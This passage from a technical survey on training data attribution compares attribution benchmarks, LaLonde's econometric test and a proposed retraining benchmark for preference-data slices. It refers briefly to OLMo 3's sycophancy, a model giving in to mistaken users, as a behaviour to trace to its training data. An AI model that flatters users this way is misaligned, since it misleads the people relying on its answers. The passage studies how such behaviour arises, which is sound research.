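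The table gives results for Pythia-1B on the last two tasks. The toxicity columns show the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.01 for a random one. The last column shows the share of relevant examples that appeared in a method's top 50.

| Method | Toxic examples | Toxic examples, with safe refusals added | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.571 | 0.313 | 0.465 |
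| LESS | 0.704 | 0.515 | 0.500 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.493 |
| Similarity of internal activations | 0.672 | 0.498 | 0.376 |
| BM25, a word-matching search | — | — | 0.305 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 | — |

WildGuard found toxic examples best. The added refusals hardly affected it but made every attribution method much worse. Gradient methods did better at tracing facts, but their advantage nearly disappeared with Llama 3.1 8B, for which the best gradient method found 62.6% of the relevant examples and activation similarity found 62.5%.

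Simple methods also did well at selecting data. At the later of two pre-training checkpoints, average accuracy was 49.8% with random pages, 50.3% with gradient similarity and 50.6% with a classifier that rates educational value. The classifier took 7% more compute than random selection, and gradient similarity took 11 times as much as random selection. In fine-tuning, three random selections scored between 59.4% and 60.9% on the knowledge test MMLU. LESS scored 60.0%, within that range, and a method based on activations scored 62.4%.

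These tasks measure how useful a ranking is, and a useful ranking may not identify causes. WildGuard recognizes toxic text without any information about the model that trained on it, so its ranking cannot show which toxic examples changed that model. Jiao and colleagues also ran some retraining checks. In one, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most toxic made the retrained model safer.

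### Supporting an answer and causing it

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a benchmark called FakeWiki from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They trained nine open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on the articles and then asked the models questions about them. A method receives a model's answer and ranks the articles, and it succeeds if a correct source is in its top ten. The collection also contains "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, name and style but delete or change the facts that answer the questions.

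On plain questions, the best of eleven text-search methods succeeded 55.7% of the time, compared with 77.2% for a ranking model that the researchers trained on other articles from the benchmark. When the researchers worded the questions indirectly, the success rates fell to 12.0% and 17.7%.

In FakeWiki, a document counts as a correct source if it supports the answer, even if it didn't cause the model to give that answer. Either an article or a paraphrase of it is accepted, but if a model trained on both, removing only one might not change its answer. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation".

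A document can also cause an answer without supporting it. Matlin and colleagues note that the examples that most influence a factual answer may only strengthen general associations between names and relations, without stating the fact. OLMo 3's sycophancy is a clearer case, because a search of its preference data would find no example of a model giving in to a mistaken user.

### Newer benchmarks

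In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested why attribution methods fail by changing one property of the data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented functions and rules, using 1 to 50 documents to teach each one. As the number of documents per function rose, the share of correct documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to less than 10%, and the share EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. Some of this decline may reflect real redundancy among the documents rather than error.

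But the researchers also found a real fault in scoring documents by the gradient of the usual training loss. This gradient includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Tokens the model has learned well therefore add almost nothing to a document's score, even if they state the fact in question. When the researchers removed this factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The factor σ(−M) in the influence formula for DPO has a similar effect on preference pairs.

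The correction also improved TRAK's rankings in a retraining test on an older set of facts. Accuracy on those facts dropped by 8% when the researchers retrained without the documents ranked highest by the original scores, and by 40% when they used the corrected scores.

Two methods can get similar benchmark results and still select different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared the rankings of 12 methods on five tasks and seven models. The rankings agreed moderately when methods used the same kind of information, such as gradients, but agreed little when they used different kinds. A developer could therefore get quite different lists of suspect training examples from methods that use different kinds of information.

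None of these benchmarks uses preference pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trains models on five DPO datasets and tests them on 14 tasks, but it compares whole datasets and does not score attribution methods. None of the benchmarks includes matching, instruments or double machine learning either, and probably none could, because they require a score for every training example or document. A causal estimator gives the average effect of one treatment across many units, so it needs a different kind of test.

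### LaLonde's test

Economists have such a test. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, used an American program that gave temporary jobs to people who had struggled to find work. The program chose participants at random from qualified applicants, so comparing them with the other qualified applicants gave the true effect, apart from chance error. The program raised yearly earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men.

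LaLonde then replaced the randomized control group with people from national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have had to do. With one of these comparison groups, the raw difference in earnings for women was −$3,357. Adjusting for age, education and race gave −$2,143, and difference-in-differences gave +$3,097. Without the experimental result, an economist could not have known which estimate to believe.

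A placebo test, which applies the method to an outcome the treatment cannot have affected, would have revealed part of the problem. The adjusted comparison gave a difference of −$4,882 in women's earnings for 1975, when the true effect was zero because the training had not started.

*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes how, in 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba applied propensity scores to the men for whom they had an extra year of earnings records. The estimates came close to the experimental effect for this group, $1,794, mainly because Dehejia and Wahba discarded people in the surveys who were unlike the participants.

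Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the data and found that modern methods give similar estimates once the two groups overlap. However, the placebo tests generally failed, which suggests that unrecorded differences remained. Agreement between matching and double machine learning is weak evidence that either is right, because both assume there are no unrecorded confounders. Imbens and Xu's answer to LaLonde's question is that such methods sometimes recover the experimental result.

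### A version for preference slices

Researchers could run a similar test on training data. They would have one advantage over LaLonde, because a developer can train models using the same recipe with and without a slice of the data, while a person cannot both join a job program and stay out of it. The design below is a proposal.

The developer draws 200 training recipes at random, each a combination of model size, SFT dataset, learning rate and seed. For each recipe, the developer trains one model on data with the validating slice and another on the same data with an equal number of neutral pairs in its place. The developer then measures the sycophancy rate of all 400 models and of the SFT checkpoints they started from. The benchmark effect is the difference in sycophancy rate between the two models in each recipe, averaged over all recipes. With seed noise of 2 points, its standard error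 is 2√2/√200 = 0.2 points. A linear datamodeling score requires about as many runs.

The neutral pairs should cover the same topics as the slice. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Counterfactual Gate-Support Decomposition*, note that a filter can remove 5% of one topic and 95% of another, so it changes the mix of topics as well as the choice of examples within each. They separated the two effects by training on four datasets, combining filtered or unfiltered examples with the original or altered topic mix. This was impossible for one mathematics filter because some topics had no examples left after filtering, which is a failure of positivity within the data itself.

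The developer then hides one of each recipe's two models, since a company's records would contain only one. The developer uses a biased rule to choose which model the analyst sees.

| Chance that the analyst sees the model with the slice | Methods that should recover the effect |
|---|---|
| 50% for every recipe | All of them, including a raw comparison |
| 80% for large models and 20% for small ones, with size recorded | Matching and double machine learning |
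| Higher for recipes with a flattering SFT dataset, which the records omit | Difference-in-differences, if that dataset raises the starting rate but not the later gain |
| 100% for large models and 0% for small ones | Difference-in-differences, if both sizes would have gained equally without the slice |

To test instrumental variables, the developer adds a recorded coin toss that raises the chance of seeing the model with the slice by 40 percentage points. The developer could also bias the toss toward recipes with the flattering SFT dataset, to measure how much error this adds to the estimate.

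Each analyst receives the visible models and the records, and reports an effect with a 95% interval. Because both models already exist for every recipe, the developer can repeat the selection 1,000 times without any more training. If τ is the benchmark effect and τ̂ is an estimate, the main measures are

bias = average of (τ̂ − τ)

root-mean-square error = √(average of (τ̂ − τ)²)

The developer should also report how often the interval contains τ and how often the estimate has the wrong sign. Together, these metrics cover size, sign and uncertainty, which the linear datamodeling score does not measure.

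The test can also include influence functions. They use a model trained with the slice to predict the effect of replacing that slice, and the developer compares this prediction with the measured difference for the same recipe. Seed noise gives a single measured difference a standard error of 2.8 points, so the comparison should average over perhaps 20 recipes, which reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points.

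Two checks would make the results easier to trust. The SFT checkpoints provide a placebo test, because the slice cannot have affected a model that has not yet trained on it. The developer can also repeat the whole experiment with a randomly chosen slice, whose effect should be near zero. Han and colleagues used a similar check, replacing their filter with random selection 200 times to see how large an effect could arise by chance.

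The weak point of this design is the selection rule. If the rule depends on model size, a method's success shows only that it can adjust for model size, while a real company's choices may depend on factors that nobody recorded. Copying the rule from a company's past decisions would help. A harder test, closer to LaLonde's, would replace the visible models trained without the slice with models that other organizations have published. The 400 runs test only one slice and one behavior, so success with sycophancy would not guarantee success with refusals.

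### The methods compared

The table summarizes the six approaches. The evidence column lists the strongest application to training data, or the nearest one.

| Method | Estimand | Unit | Information needed | Main assumption | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random retraining | Average effect of including data | Training run | Full control of training | The inclusion rate fits the question | Tens of runs for a slice, thousands for one pair | Ilyas and colleagues predicted the effects of removing groups of images with a correlation of 0.96 |
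| Influence functions | Effect of a small change in an example's weight | Training example | Model, data and gradients; some versions need checkpoints | A straight line describes the change well | From one pass over the data to several times the original training | MAGIC predicted losses after random 1% removals with a correlation of 0.97 |
| Matching | Average effect on treated units | Run, model or fact | Records of treatments, outcomes and confounders | No hidden confounders; positivity | Little compute if the models exist | Elazar and colleagues estimated the effects of word counts, without a direct retraining check |
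| Double machine learning | Average effect, sometimes weighted | Run, prompt or preference pair | The same records for many units | As for matching, plus accurate predictions | Little compute if the units exist | Chen and colleagues used it for prompts; no retraining check on training data seems to exist |
| Instruments | Effect on units whose treatment the instrument changes | Run or text | A random or nearly random influence on the treatment | The instrument acts only through the treatment | About six times as many runs as randomization if it changes 40% of treatments | Jia and Nagaraj estimated the effect of Books3 on name guessing |
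| Difference-in-differences | Average effect on treated units | Text or run | Measurements before and after, and an untreated group | Parallel trends | Saved checkpoints and repeated testing | Lesci and colleagues measured memorization in Pythia |

Only the first two rows include a direct comparison with retraining. Those results concern image classifiers and prediction error, not the behavior of a model after preference training.

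### Five kinds of claim

Matlin and colleagues distinguish five questions about training data, each needing its own evidence. The table applies these questions to results on preference and other post-training data.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Influence scores for examples of bad career advice | That the same data will matter in a later training decision |
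| What might explain the contribution? | The contrast between the two teachers that wrote OLMo 3's pairs | That the model depends on the pattern people noticed |
| Does the relationship predict new outcomes? | Bhalla and colleagues' forecasts of how DPO would change responses | What would happen if someone changed the data |
| Does changing the data help? | The 63% fall in harmful responses after filtering OLMo 2's pairs | That the explanation was right, or that the change would work elsewhere |
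| How do the data shape the model's computation? | A direction for sycophancy inside the model, if separate tests support it | Which data to choose next |

A high linear datamodeling score shows that a method can predict how a model's outputs change with its training data, but only for random subsets like those in the test. FakeWiki results show which documents support an answer. This may suggest an explanation, but it does not establish that those documents contributed to the model's answer. An analysis of annotators' choices is not enough by itself to answer any of the five questions.

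If its assumptions hold, the Books3 estimate supports the claim that including the books contributed to better name guessing, but not that a future model should train on them. Passing the proposed test would be evidence for a method, but each new estimate from that method would still depend on whether its assumptions held for the new data.

A developer does not have to answer these questions in order. For instance, they could filter OLMo 2's preference pairs without knowing how those pairs had changed the model's internals.
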